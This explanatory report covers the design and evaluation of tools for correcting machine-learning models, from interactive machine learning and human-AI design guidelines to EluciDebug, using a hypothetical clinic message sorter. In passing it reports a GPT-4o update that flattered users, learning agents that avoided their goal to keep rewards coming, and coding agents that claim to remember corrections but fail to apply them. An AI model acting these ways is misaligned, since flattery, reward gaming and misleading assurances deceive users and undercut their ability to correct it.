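# Designing and evaluating tools that let people correct machine-learning models

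## Tools for correcting a model and the people who use them

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples, so a person who spots a mistake in its output usually has no line of code to fix. A correction tool is software that gives them another way to change the model's behaviour. They may relabel an output or adjust which words or image regions the model relies on. With recent systems, they often just describe the change they want in writing. Researchers use the term interactive machine learning for the wider practice of training or adjusting a model in short cycles, with a person checking the result each time. Dudley and Kristensson (2018), in *A Review of User Interface Design for Interactive Machine Learning*, describe a tight "set-and-check" loop in which the user supplies some information, the system updates the model, and the user compares the changed model with what they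 wanted. The user does not need a deep understanding of the model to do this.

### The correction cycle

Suppose a clinic receives several hundred written messages a day from its patients and uses software to label each one "urgent" or "routine". Nurses read the urgent messages first, and they can correct the software when they find a message with the wrong label. This clinic is hypothetical, but real care teams do have to read patients' messages and judge how urgent each one is. Messages to physicians through online patient portals rose 157% over pre-pandemic levels, according to *Inbox message prioritization and management approaches in primary care*. *The Effects of an Online Patient Portal* describes an outpatient cancer department where a nurse has a dedicated "in-basket management" role, which involves reading, triaging and answering patients' messages. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented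 population* notes growing interest in software that scans messages and flags the urgent ones, because it might bring pressing cases to clinicians without extra triage staff.

Suppose a patient writes that her knee has been swelling since Tuesday's injection and feels warm. A model that sorts messages for a nurse gives the output "routine". Next to the output, the tool lists the words that most affected the decision. "Injection" and "Tuesday" made the model more likely to choose "routine", and "swelling" had little effect. This list is the explanation, meaning whatever the tool shows about why the model gave an output. The nurse responds with a correction, and the software uses it to update the model before later messages are sorted. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021), a survey of such systems for text, divides the process after the output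 into three steps: explain, collect feedback, and update. A team can go through these steps once, as a single repair, or repeat them, with a new explanation after every update.

Some tools give no explanation. The nurse can then only guess at the sorter's logic from how its behaviour changes after each correction. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) points out that this makes it hard to foresee which correction would help. She chooses her corrections based on her mental model of the sorter, which is her idea, right or wrong, of how it works.

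The nurse could give two kinds of feedback on the knee message. "This message is urgent" is instance-level feedback, which corrects one output. "The word 'swelling' should count towards urgent" is feature-level feedback, which corrects what the model relies on (a feature is any property of the input that the model uses, here a word). Teso and colleagues draw the same contrast with EluciDebug, a research prototype that sorts email. In an ordinary email sorter, a user can label a colleague's message about baseball as personal but can't directly control which words the sorter will then use. EluciDebug lets the user raise or lower the weight of individual words. A new label doesn't specify why the message is urgent, so after the nurse moves the knee message, the model may come to treat "injection" as the sign of urgency. Feature-level feedback gives the reason and affects many messages at once,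 but it can also cause mistakes, such as marking "the swelling has gone down, thank you" as urgent.

### Who gives the corrections, and how to tell whether they helped

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni distinguish the feedback provider from the model developer, who trains the model and organises the correction process, though they note that one person sometimes does both jobs. But developers of a classifier for medical records rarely know enough medicine to judge its explanations, so they may bring in doctors as consultants. After release, the system's users can take over giving feedback.

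Those people are the intended users, also called end users. They rely on the model's output in their own work or life, usually without training in machine learning. At the clinic they are the nurses. Much research replaces them with crowd workers or simulated users. A crowd worker is paid per task on an online platform, and might label fifty made-up patient messages without ever having worked in a clinic. A simulated user is a program that supplies the corrections, such as a script that looks up the right label for each message and corrects the sorter when its label differs. In one experiment that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe, the researchers flipped the labels on a random 10% of the training data. Whenever the explanation pointed to a suspicious example, they supplied the true label as though it had come from a person. A script like that leaves out the interruptions of real work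 and the disagreements between colleagues about what "urgent" means.

No matter who corrects the model, someone has to check that it improved. Testing it again on the knee message proves little, because the nurse just corrected the model on that message. Evaluators therefore use held-out data, which are examples kept out of both training and correction. The clinic might set aside 500 messages, have experienced nurses agree on the right pile for each, and use them only to score the sorter.

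The usual score for a classifier of this kind is F1. Say 50 of the 500 held-out messages are urgent, and the sorter flags 60, of which 40 really are. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are right, is 40/60, or 0.67. Its recall, the share of true cases that it finds, is 40/50, or 0.80. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.73

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high. Accuracy would give a higher number but is less informative. This sorter files 94% of the messages correctly, but a sorter that called every message routine would reach 90% while missing every urgent patient, and its F1 for urgent messages would be 0. F1 is still an imperfect measure for a clinic because it gives precision and recall equal weight, while missing an infection does more harm than checking a refill request unnecessarily.

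*Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) reports an urgency classifier for portal messages that scored 0.81, averaged over the urgency classes. A small general-purpose language model given an instruction but no examples scored 0.295. A language model wrote all the messages, including the test messages, so the 0.81 is weak evidence of how the classifier would do with real patients.

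### How research on correction turned to its users

Before correction tools, people who knew the subject relied on a specialist to change the model for them. *Power to the People*, by Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, describes a project in which machine-learning practitioners grouped protein structures for biochemists. The practitioners computed a grouping and met with the biochemists, who objected that two proteins belonged together or that a cluster was too small. The practitioners then adjusted the parameters for the next meeting. This process frustrated the team, so it built algorithms that let people try many groupings in one sitting.

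*Interactive Machine Learning* (2003), by Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen, gave this faster way of working its popular name, although Dudley and Kristensson also count a 2001 system by Ware and colleagues among the early efforts. Fails and Olsen's program, Crayons, was for interface designers who wanted software to respond to a camera. *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction*, also by Fails and Olsen, describes such work as otherwise completely beyond most designers' skills. A designer brushed a few strokes of colour over a photograph to mark areas such as skin and background. The program trained a classifier on those pixels, applied it to the whole image and showed the result, and the designer painted over any mistakes. Knox's course slides, also titled *Interactive Machine Learning*, reproduce the 2003 paper's example of a hand. The first strokes produced a classifier that labelled too much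 of the image as background. Marking more skin recovered most of the hand but caused some of the background to be labelled as skin, which another round of painting corrected. Crayons had to retrain while the designer waited, whereas machine learning at the time generally assumed that training could take days.

By 2014 there were enough of these systems for Amershi and colleagues to argue that researchers were neglecting the people who used them. In interactive machine learning, they wrote, updates are rapid, focused on one aspect of the model, and incremental, so none changes the model drastically. People watch each update and adapt what they do next. Because the user and the model influence each other, researchers can't properly evaluate the system separately from its users.

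In one of their case studies, a robot that chose its own questions learned faster than one that waited for examples, but the people teaching it found the constant questions annoying, and some reported that they began to "turn their brain off". In others, people trained software agents by giving them rewards, and gave more positive rewards than negative ones. With a common class of learning algorithms, this led many agents to avoid the goal people were teaching them to reach, presumably because reaching it would end the supply of rewards. A simulated user that gave positive and negative rewards by a neutral formula would not have revealed this problem.

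Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's survey, published seven years later, covers 15 studies in which people corrected a language-processing model after seeing explanations of it. All used English data, and most concerned text classifiers much like the clinic's. In a typical study, crowd workers looked at the words behind ten of a classifier's predictions and marked the ones that should not have mattered. The researchers deleted these words from the training data and retrained the classifier, which did better after each of three rounds on text unlike its training data.

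Of the 15 studies tabulated in the survey, seven recruited selected participants, four used simulation, three used crowd workers and one did not report its setting. Some of the seven recruited people who already knew machine learning, so not all of them were tests with intended users.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni had not seen this research widely deployed, and they suspected that the set-up was too hard to reproduce outside a laboratory. They advised anyone trying to deploy it to follow the 18 guidelines for human-AI interaction that Amershi and colleagues published in 2019, and to test with potential end users, "not just via simulation or crowdsourcing". They reasoned that human factors matter greatly in real use, and that the few experiments on whether giving feedback raises or lowers trust had produced conflicting results.

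### Correcting assistants and agents today

Correction controls have since reached ordinary products, mostly in a form the survey did not cover. Users can correct an assistant built on a large language model by telling it in plain language what to change. Several assistants also keep a memory, a store of notes about the user that the assistant uses in later conversations. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, from August 2026, describes short files, sorted by topic, that a user can read, edit or delete. Someone who corrects their company's old name in one file should get the right name in every later conversation. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes similar controls, along with custom instructions, in which the user states how the assistant should respond.

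ChatGPT also comes fairly close to the full cycle of output, explanation, correction and update. Under an answer, it may list the past chats, files or saved memories that contributed to it. The user can sometimes mark a source as relevant or not relevant, which is effectively feature-level feedback. However, OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor that shaped the response.

Agents are systems that carry out a task in many steps, and people can correct their plans before the work starts. OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* explains that the user can edit a proposed research plan before the agent begins and interrupt the agent later to change its focus. In *Cocoa*, Feng et al. (2026) go further with a research prototype that lets a scientist and an agent edit a shared plan and divide up the steps. The scientist can also rewrite what the agent produces along the way, for example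 by adding papers it failed to find.

Revising a plan fixes that plan but doesn't guarantee that the next one will be better. Similarly, when the nurse at the clinic moves the knee message to the urgent pile, the patient gets her call today, but unless the software also updates the model, the next message about a swollen knee will still go to the routine pile. A tool can correct only the current output while its users believe they are also changing the model's future behaviour.

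A person who clicks thumbs-down is judging one answer, but the click may help change the model for everybody. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, using an added training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI assessed that the ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, had combined with other changes to weaken the main training signal that had kept flattery in check.

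Coding agents often fail to follow a user's corrections even when those corrections have been stored. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected cases from real transcripts in which a user had corrected a coding agent, then built 19 new tasks to which the same preferences applied. Without any record of the corrections, agents running on six models followed 31.6% of the applicable preferences. With a widely used memory system, they followed 42.5%. Putting all the rules into the agent's context as plain sentences raised the figure to 55.0%. Agents did best, at 70.1%, when the rules included when they applied and how to check them, and software ran the checks while the agent worked. When agents failed, they had often retrieved the correction, or even repeated it in their plan, but did not apply it in the finished work.

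Where the user makes the correction also matters. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) examines agents that saved a user's claim in their notes and later made errors because of it. Two turns of explicitly editing the notes reduced those errors from 35.3% to 29.9% in one agent and from 36.5% to 30.9% in another, and editing worked better than retracting the claim in conversation. The improvement was modest, and about three quarters of the saved claims remained in the notes afterwards.

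Vahdat and Vaezipoor (2026) argue in *Decision Context* that the harder problem is knowing when a stored correction applies. In their tests, an agent received corrections while working on one company and then had to apply them to another. Retrieving passages from old sessions gave 55% compliance, while turning the corrections into explicit rules and supplying each rule at the step where it was needed gave 95%. The researchers wrote the corrections themselves and a language model graded the results, so the figures show how well the method can work with clear feedback, but not how well it works with feedback from a hurried user.

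Some corrections should apply only to the current task. *MindMemOS* (2026) describes a memory system for agents that keeps such corrections out of long-term storage. A nurse who tells the sorter to treat questions about the flu clinic as routine may mean this week, every flu season, or only the messages now on her screen, and her instruction may not specify which.

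## Choosing and applying design guidelines

When a nurse tells the sorter to treat flu-clinic questions as routine, and nobody can tell how long she means, the tool's design is at fault. A designer could have found this fault before any nurse used the tool by checking the planned interface against design guidelines, which are short rules drawn from earlier research and products. The guidelines that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni recommended for correction tools come mainly from Microsoft. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) sets out 18 rules for products whose users deal directly with an AI feature.

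### Where the 18 guidelines came from

The team collected 168 recommendations from companies' guidance, articles about AI design and research papers. Three members grouped these into 35 concepts. They then cut the list to 20 by dropping concepts that were too vague to design for (such as "build trust"), applied to only one kind of product, or were not specific to AI.

Eleven team members tested the 20 guidelines on 13 products in a modified heuristic evaluation. Normally, a few evaluators check an interface against a list of guidelines and note where it breaks them. Here they also noted where a product followed a guideline, because they were testing the guidelines more than the products. The team then merged guidelines that overlapped, split those that covered several things at once, and removed some that evaluators could rarely or never observe. One removed guideline advised being "especially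 conservative in the beginning", which the team thought mattered for the model but was hard to see or design for in an interface. The final 18 therefore concern things a person can check by looking at the product. This is a limitation for correction tools, because a lot can go wrong during the model update, which users don't see.

In the main test, 49 practitioners of interface design and research inspected 20 popular products, two in each of ten categories such as email, navigation and music recommendation. Each person took one feature of a product they knew and looked for examples of every guideline. After cleaning the answers, the team had 785 examples:

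- 313 applications, where the product followed the guideline
- 277 violations
- 89 neutral examples
- 106 judgments that the guideline "does not apply"

Participants searched for both applications and violations of the guidelines, so these totals don't measure how often products break them. The totals are good evidence that designers can recognise the guidelines in many kinds of product, but they provide no evidence that users benefit.

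### The guidelines that govern correction

Eight of the 18 bear directly on correction, and they are easiest to follow in the order in which a nurse would need them.

Before correcting a model, a user needs to know how often it is wrong and what it based its decision on. Guideline 2 is "Make clear how well the system can do what it can do". One email product partly met it with a help page, which explained that the filter would improve with use and that users could teach or override it. Participants in the test reported more violations of guideline 11, "Make clear why the system did what it did", than of most other guidelines. One participant inspecting an email filter could not find out whether it had marked a message as unimportant because of the content, the sender or something else.

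Three guidelines cover the correction itself. Under guideline 9, "Support efficient correction", users should be able to easily edit or recover from a wrong output. A navigation app that saved the wrong parking location let the driver drag the marker to the right place, while an activity tracker let people delete a wrong step count but not change it. Under guideline 15, "Encourage granular feedback", users should be able to express preferences during normal use, for example by marking an email as important when the filter had not. Under guideline 17, "Provide global controls", users should have settings that change what the system monitors and how it behaves everywhere. One email product violated this guideline because users could only turn the filter on or off.

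Even specialists mixed these up. When the team tried out its draft, guideline 9 read "allow efficient correction" and guideline 17 read "allow coarse controls". Several evaluators listed changing a setting as an example of guideline 9. The mistake is understandable because both actions get rid of an unwanted result, and neither phrase specified whether the change should affect one output or all of them. The team added the word "global" to guideline 17. In the 49-person test, participants no longer confused the two to any notable degree, but they confused guideline 17 with guideline 15 six times. The team reworded both, and nine of 11 experts then found them easy to tell apart.

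Users can make the same mistake with the actual controls. When the nurse moves the knee message to the urgent pile, she fixes one output. If the sorter also learns from the move, she has given it feedback. If she adds a rule that swelling after an injection is always urgent, she has changed a global setting. The label on each control should specify which of these will happen.

The remaining three guidelines apply after the correction. Guideline 16 is "Convey the consequences of user actions". A music app followed it by showing a pop-up when someone pressed "like" or "dislike", explaining that they would get more or fewer recommendations of that kind. Guideline 14, "Update and adapt cautiously", means limiting disruptive changes. A shopper who had been looking at tennis balls clicked on one camera and saw all the recommendations switch to electronics. Guideline 18, "Notify users about changes",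 covers new or updated capabilities. One participant felt that a music service's recommendations changed slightly every week, with no explanation of what was different.

Guideline 14 is hard to judge in a single session because the evaluator mostly sees the model in one state. If the sorter retrains overnight, or shifts gradually over a month of corrections, an evaluator who uses it for an hour will not see the change. One participant complained about this, and nobody reported an example of guideline 14 for either of the two activity trackers. Evaluators need to see the tool before and after an update.

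The guidelines can also conflict. Amershi and colleagues note that the consequences of a user's action may be hard to convey if a system relies on a complex model and keeps learning from behaviour. With such a model, the clinic's developers could not predict the exact effect of relabelling one message. They could still explain what would happen to the correction, such as when the software would use it.

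### Inspecting the clinic sorter

Suppose the clinic has a working version of the sorter and wants to find its worst interface problems before the nurses start using it. It recruits two designers who have done usability inspections and one nurse who reads patients' messages. The usability researcher Jakob Nielsen recommends two or three evaluators when they have both usability experience and knowledge of the product. Few people at a clinic have both, so the designers provide the usability experience and the nurse provides the knowledge of the product.

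The evaluators work on a test copy with invented messages, so the inspection doesn't delay replies to patients. They agree on a few tasks that cover the whole cycle: find the knee message in the routine pile, work out why it is there, move it, find out what the move will change, and set a rule for the flu clinic.

Each evaluator then works alone for about an hour. For every guideline, they record an example, a screenshot, and whether the sorter follows the guideline, breaks it, or the guideline does not apply. They also need a separate option for "I could not find an example". Microsoft's form lacked one, and in 73 cases participants chose "does not apply" when they had found no example. In another 20 cases, they chose it for a violation.

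The next day, after the sorter has retrained on their corrections, the evaluators repeat the tasks with the same messages plus some new ones. They can catch violations of guidelines 14 and 18 only in this second session. Finally, the group merges its notes, removes duplicates, and ranks the problems by how badly each could affect a patient. The table gives one violation and repair for each of four guidelines.

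| Guideline | Violation | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| 9: efficient correction | Moving the knee message takes five clicks, and the nurse can't undo it. | Put an "urgent" button beside each message, with an undo option. |
| 16: consequences of actions | The message moves, but nothing on the screen indicates whether similar messages will go to the urgent pile in future. | Show a short notice: "Moved. The sorter will also learn from this tonight." |
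| 17: global controls | The only setting turns the sorter on or off. | Let the head nurse add clinic-wide rules with an end date, such as "flu-clinic questions are routine until 31 January". |
| 14: cautious updates | The evaluators moved three messages about swelling. The next day the sorter marks almost every message with that word as urgent, including "the swelling has gone down, thank you". | Before an update takes effect, list the recent messages that would change piles and let a senior nurse approve or reject it. |

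The repairs affect one another. By the time a nurse undoes a move the next morning, the sorter has already learned from it. The undo button must therefore reverse the move on the screen and also remove the correction from the training data, or the model will still reflect it.

A more serious weakness of the repair for guideline 16 is that the evaluators would approve the notice even if a bug made the software discard every correction, because they inspect only what the interface displays. Someone with access to the code has to trace a few corrections from the button and confirm that they reach the updated model.

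### Whether following the guidelines helps

Microsoft's test did not establish whether people are better off with products that follow the guidelines. Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys* with 18 surveys, one per guideline. Participants read short descriptions of two fictional office products that were identical except that one followed the guideline and the other broke it. They rated both on seven-point scales for qualities such as trust and feeling in control, then chose the one they would rather use. Some participants read that the AI worked well "most of the time" and others that it "sometimes" did.

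The researchers collected 1,300 survey responses from crowd workers in the United States. They discarded the surveys for guidelines 2 and 16 because the two product descriptions had not differed as intended. The other 16 surveys had 1,043 responses from people who passed an attention check, and 904 of those responses (87%) favoured the product that followed the guideline.

They measured how much a guideline changed the ratings using generalised eta squared, which estimates the share of the variation in a rating that the guideline accounts for. They counted values from 0.02 as small, from 0.13 as medium and from 0.26 as large. The results for four of the guidelines on correction were as follows.

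| Guideline | How the two products differed | Preferred the product that followed it | Effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Users could or could not adjust a slide layout that the software suggested | 56 of 60 | Control 0.32, trust 0.20, reliability 0.19, productivity 0.18 |
| 15 | Users could or could not give feedback on suggested charts | 60 of 66 | Small (at least 0.02 but below 0.13) on nearly all ratings |
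| 16 | After a "like" or "dislike", the software showed a message or only changed the button's colour | Survey discarded | None |
| 17 | Users could or could not mark a contact's emails as always important | 58 of 65 | Control 0.10, usefulness 0.06, trust 0.05, reliability 0.03 |

Each survey described a different feature, and Li and colleagues warn against comparing them, so the table does not show that guideline 9 matters more than guideline 17.

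The vignette for guideline 9 was also about editing an output. A person who adjusts a suggested slide layout gets a better slide without necessarily changing the model. The large effect on feeling in control is evidence for letting people fix outputs, but it is little evidence about letting them correct a model. The results for guideline 15 are more relevant to correcting a model. In that survey, 21 participants preferred the product with the feedback option because they thought it would learn from their feedback. A designer who adds a feedback button should expect users to assume this, and should either make the product learn from feedback or state on the screen that it doesn't.

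The failed surveys are useful too. For guideline 16, the researchers intended the colour change as an example of a product that conveyed nothing, but 47 of 62 participants noticed that it conveyed something. Seventeen liked the colour change and disliked the message. The clinic might therefore show its full notice the first few times a nurse moves a message and a smaller sign after that. For guideline 2, one product offered designs "you might like" and the other designs "you will like". Of 60 participants, 22 could not tell the two descriptions apart, and another 20 saw the different wording but did not connect it with how well the product might work. Most participants missed this even though they were paid to compare the descriptions, so a busy nurse is unlikely to learn the sorter's error rate from the word "might".

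In the survey for guideline 11, all but one of the 65 participants preferred the product that offered an explanation of its recommendations, and the guideline had a medium effect on trust (0.14). But the vignette mentioned only that an explanation was available, without giving its content. Li and colleagues caution that people may trust a system because it has an explanation, no matter how little the explanation tells them.

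These participants read about fictional products and didn't correct anything themselves. They compared a product that had a useful control with an otherwise identical product that lacked it, and the control was described as taking no time to use. Most people will prefer the first product under those conditions. Their answers can't show whether they would use the control on a busy day, whether their corrections would be right, or whether the model would improve. Reading that the AI worked well only "sometimes" also made little difference to the effects of most guidelines, but the researchers acknowledge that reading a sentence is not equivalent to using a frustrating product over time. Crowd workers who use office software may also want different things from nurses who are responsible for patients' safety.

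Averages can also hide differences between users. In *Human-AI Interaction for Diverse Humans*, Anderson, Li and colleagues (2021) reanalysed the answers of 1,016 of the same participants, who had also filled in a questionnaire on five aspects of their cognitive style: attitude to risk, confidence with computers, motivation for using technology, way of processing information, and way of learning new software. For each aspect, the researchers split each experiment's participants at the median and compared the two groups' ratings.

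Both risk-averse and risk-tolerant people gave higher ratings to the product that let them adjust the suggested layout, as guideline 9 recommends. But the risk-averse group found it less useful than the risk-tolerant group did, by 0.58 standard deviations, and expected to be less productive with it, by 0.57. In the test of guideline 11, which recommends giving an explanation, risk-averse participants felt less in control than risk-tolerant ones by 0.54 standard deviations without an explanation and by 0.45 with one. The second difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers report that the gap closed, but "narrowed slightly" would be a fairer description.

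Anderson and colleagues count 114 such differences between styles, spread over 15 of the 16 experiments. Chance could account for a good number of them. With 16 experiments, ten ratings and five styles, there were 800 possible differences, and the researchers looked at plots of the data before choosing which ones to test. They corrected for multiple tests only where they had tested more than half of a product's ratings. The direction of the differences is more persuasive. In about 87% of them, the product worked less well for people at the same end of the scale, the end that includes people who avoid risk or have less confidence with computers.

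Participants' comments suggest why a correction tool could worry risk-averse people. One risk-averse participant, writing about software that chose definitions of acronyms, feared relying on it too much and added that if it made a mistake, "of course I would be the one held responsible". A nurse could reasonably think the same about a sorter she retrained herself. An undo button and a preview of an update's effects might reassure her. The reanalysis can't confirm this, or show whether a cautious nurse would make fewer or better corrections than her colleagues, because it uses the same answers about fictional products.

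### Guidance for generative systems and agents

Besides Microsoft's list, a team can use Google's *People + AI Guidebook* or the principles of explanatory debugging, a narrower set that Todd Kulesza and colleagues wrote for tools in which people correct a model through its explanations. Anderson and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 200 guidelines from Apple, Google and Microsoft, which found that Apple and Google wrote mainly with developers in mind, while Microsoft focused on the user.

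Google's guidebook includes advice on designing for the people who label data, and on designing and evaluating the reward function, which defines success for the model. Weisz, He and colleagues (2024) argue in *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* that this advice fits poorly with systems that generate text or images, since these often need no new labels and have no false alarms to count. The advice fits the clinic's sorter well, because every nurse who moves a message is labelling data and the clinic has to decide how many unnecessary alarms it will accept to avoid missing one infection. Microsoft's team left such decisions out of its 18 guidelines because they belong to the model and not the interface. A team building a classifier can therefore use Microsoft's list for the screen and Google's advice for the labels and the definition of success.

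Weisz and colleagues at IBM wrote separate guidance for generative systems because these systems can produce different outputs from the same request. They offer six principles with four strategies each, and several of the strategies concern correction. Designers can let both the user and the system edit the output, and provide ways to improve it, such as regenerating it or offering alternatives. They can also help users describe what they want in the request. To change how the system behaves later, they can collect feedback to improve its training and let it learn the user's preferences.

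It is useful to separate correcting one output from changing later ones. Suppose a clinic's software drafts replies to patients, and it suggests that a patient with a swollen knee rest and apply ice. The nurse changes the draft to ask her to come in today. That edit fixes the reply, but the clinic has to decide separately whether it should also affect the next draft about a swollen knee. The nurse needs to know what the clinic decided.

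The IBM researchers also distinguish two reasons why an output may disappoint. It may contain a flaw, such as a false statement, or it may not match what the user wanted because the request did not express it. They expect the second problem to remain even if better models remove the first. The most useful correction for the second problem is a clearer request, since nothing is wrong with the model.

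They disagree in part with Microsoft's guideline 11, arguing that an explanation of how the system made a picture or paragraph may matter less to someone who only wants a good one. That seems right for a person who will edit the result or try again, but it is less convincing for someone who also wants the next result to be better, because that person needs some idea of what caused the problem.

To develop the principles, the researchers reviewed earlier work, collected comments from a workshop and from colleagues, then ran a modified heuristic evaluation like Microsoft's. Eighteen evaluators from IBM, most of them designers, examined nine generative products, with two people on each. They found 286 examples of the principles in use, as well as features that the draft had missed. The researchers therefore added three strategies: editing outputs together, helping users with their requests,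 and teaching the system about the user. All three concern correcting or steering the system, which is the main subject of this report and was the draft's weakest area.

Two IBM product teams then tried the principles in 90-minute workshops. A team of four, working on an existing tool for testing prompts, produced 46 design ideas. A team of ten, planning a conversational assistant for user research, produced 56. One participant thought a team could not apply the principle "Design for Imperfection" until it had studied what users expected from the outputs. In a separate session, 62 people used the principles to inspect a newly released IBM product. In an hour, they found ten usability problems and proposed six feature ideas. The product's team put several of their recommendations on its roadmap.

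This is decent evidence that designers can understand the principles and get ideas from them. But as in Microsoft's original test, most of the people who judged the guidance were designers, and nobody measured whether the resulting products were easier to correct. The evaluators and both product teams also came from the company that wrote the principles.

None of the 24 strategies deals specifically with an agent that carries out a long task or remembers past corrections. Microsoft's older guidelines cover part of this gap. Letting a user edit an agent's research plan is a form of efficient correction (guideline 9), and memory files that a user can read, change and delete are a global control (guideline 17). Guideline 16, on conveying the consequences of user actions, is much harder to satisfy, because Zhou and colleagues found in *TellOnce* that coding agents often fail to follow a correction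 even after storing it. If such an agent replies "I'll do that from now on", it misleads the user about what the correction will achieve. A more accurate reply would confirm that the agent has saved the rule, show where the user can edit it, and warn that the agent may not always follow it.

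## Designing what users see and what they can change

A designer who follows Microsoft's guidelines will explain the sorter's decisions and let nurses correct them, but must still choose which explanation to show and which control to build. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) gives more specific advice for explanatory debugging, in which the user corrects the model by editing its explanation. For example, if the sorter's word list gives "swelling" almost no weight, the nurse raises the weight in the list.

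### Principles for explanations and corrections

Three of the principles concern the explanation. It should be sound, meaning that everything in it is true of the model; complete, meaning that it leaves out nothing important about how the model decides; and short and concrete enough not to overwhelm the user.

Four more concern the correction:

- Corrections should be actionable. The user changes the explanation directly and doesn't have to carry what they learned to a separate settings page.
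- They should be reversible, because users can make a model worse, and because people experiment more freely when they can go back.
- The system should always honour them. Kulesza and colleagues cite research on learning thermostats, whose users were less inclined to keep giving feedback when the device seemed to ignore it.
- Their effects should be visible in small steps. One correction may not move any message to another pile, so the tool should also show slight shifts in the model's confidence.

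Shortening an explanation can make it less sound or less complete. Explaining a neural network as a simple decision tree is easier to read but less sound, because it describes a different model. Listing only ten of the 10,000 words a model uses keeps the explanation sound but leaves out most of what the model uses.

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, varied the soundness and completeness of explanations separately. Seventeen people listened to songs chosen by a recommender and read paper sheets explaining the choices. After each song, a researcher asked why they thought the system had recommended it. People with the soundest and most complete sheets earned three of the four best scores for understanding the recommender. The researchers had expected a middling version to work best, but most of its readers scored near the bottom. Completeness seemed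 to matter more than soundness, although participants lost trust in the explanations when the researchers simplified them heavily. Each version had only a handful of readers, so these findings are tentative. Because the researcher kept questioning them, participants also had more reason to study the sheets than a busy user would.

A designer may be able to ease the conflict by revealing detail gradually. In *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, participants who could open more detail step by step took in significantly more than people who got a summary, yet reported a similar mental load. Showing all the detail at once did not consistently lead to better critiques than showing a summary. The clinic could show the three most influential words beside each message, with a link to the full list.

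Applying every correction can make the model less accurate, because a nurse may be wrong or may contradict a label she gave last month. One compromise is to blend the user's setting with the model's own estimate. Kulesza, Wong and colleagues (2009), in *Fixing the Program My Computer Learned*, rejected this for a tool with sliders, because a user who set a word's weight and then saw a different one would think the model had not followed the instruction. They chose a model that kept almost exactly the value the user had set. With such a model, the undo button is an important protection against bad corrections.

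### How a dragged bar changes the model

EluciDebug, the email-sorting prototype that Kulesza and colleagues built on these principles, keeps the explanation complete and short by simplifying the model. It sorts messages into two folders with a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. It starts with only the ten words that best separate the messages labelled so far, so one panel can list every word the model uses.

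Each word in the panel has two bars, one for each folder, showing how strongly the model links the word to that folder. The user can add or remove words, or drag a bar up or down. Arrows then show where the model's confidence rose or fell, and a grey background marks each message whose predicted folder changed.

The height of a bar depends on the probability of word w in class c:

Pr(w|c) = (p + F) / (sum of p + sum of F)

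F is the number of times the word appears in the labelled messages of that class. The pseudo-count p adds imaginary occurrences to the real ones, and both sums run over all the words in the model's vocabulary. Developers usually set p to 1 so that a word that doesn't appear in a class's labelled messages doesn't get a probability of zero. In EluciDebug, the user changes p by dragging the bar.

Suppose the clinic sorter works this way and knows ten words. The two piles are the same size, and the labelled messages in each contain 40 occurrences of those words, one of which is "swelling". With every p at 1, the probability of "swelling" is (1 + 1) / (10 + 40) = 0.04 in both piles. The sorter therefore gives a message whose only known word is "swelling" a 50% chance of being urgent.

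The nurse drags the "urgent" bar for "swelling" up, which raises p from 1 to 6. The probability in the urgent pile becomes (6 + 1) / (15 + 40) = 0.127. The message's chance of being urgent rises to 0.127 / (0.127 + 0.04), or 76%.

That correction would have less effect as the clinic labelled more messages, because F would grow while p stayed the same. EluciDebug prevents this by rescaling the pseudo-counts to keep them in the same proportion to the real counts. The table shows what happens with ten times as much labelled data.

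| Situation | "Swelling" in urgent pile | "Swelling" in routine pile | Chance that the message is urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 2/50 = 0.040 | 2/50 = 0.040 | 50% |
| After the nurse raises p to 6 | 7/55 = 0.127 | 2/50 = 0.040 | 76% |
| Ten times the data, p still 6 | 16/415 = 0.039 | 11/410 = 0.027 | 59% |
| Ten times the data, p rescaled | 70/550 = 0.127 | 20/500 = 0.040 | 76% |

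Rescaling preserves the nurse's correction, but if she was wrong, even ten times as much evidence can't outweigh it. When deciding how to retrain the model, someone also has to decide whether it matters more to preserve corrections or to let evidence outweigh mistaken ones.

Even in this tiny model, one drag has effects the nurse might not expect. The larger p increases the denominator for every word in the urgent pile. If "fever" also appeared once in each pile, a message whose only known word is "fever" would drop from 50% to 48% urgent, even though the nurse didn't change that word. A message that mentions swelling twice goes to 91%, because the model counts the evidence twice.

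The share of labelled messages in each class matters even more, because naive Bayes also multiplies by that share. If only one labelled message in ten were urgent and the word probabilities stayed the same, the nurse's correction would bring the message's probability of being urgent to just 26%, and it would remain in the routine pile.

### What happened when novices used it

Kulesza and colleagues tested EluciDebug with 77 people who had taken at most an introductory programming course. Each spent 30 minutes teaching a classifier to separate messages about hockey from messages about baseball. They started with five labelled messages on each sport and 1,185 unlabelled ones. Forty people used the full tool, while the other 37 used a version that had no explanations and only let them label messages.

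Afterwards, everyone explained how a similar classifier would sort 12 short messages. Users of the full tool scored 15.8 out of 24 for their mental models, 52% higher than the 10.4 scored by label-only users. Most of the gap came from words that the model relied on even though they had no obvious link to the topic. However, only the full-tool group had a chart of the important words during this test, so the scores partly measure how well people could read the chart.

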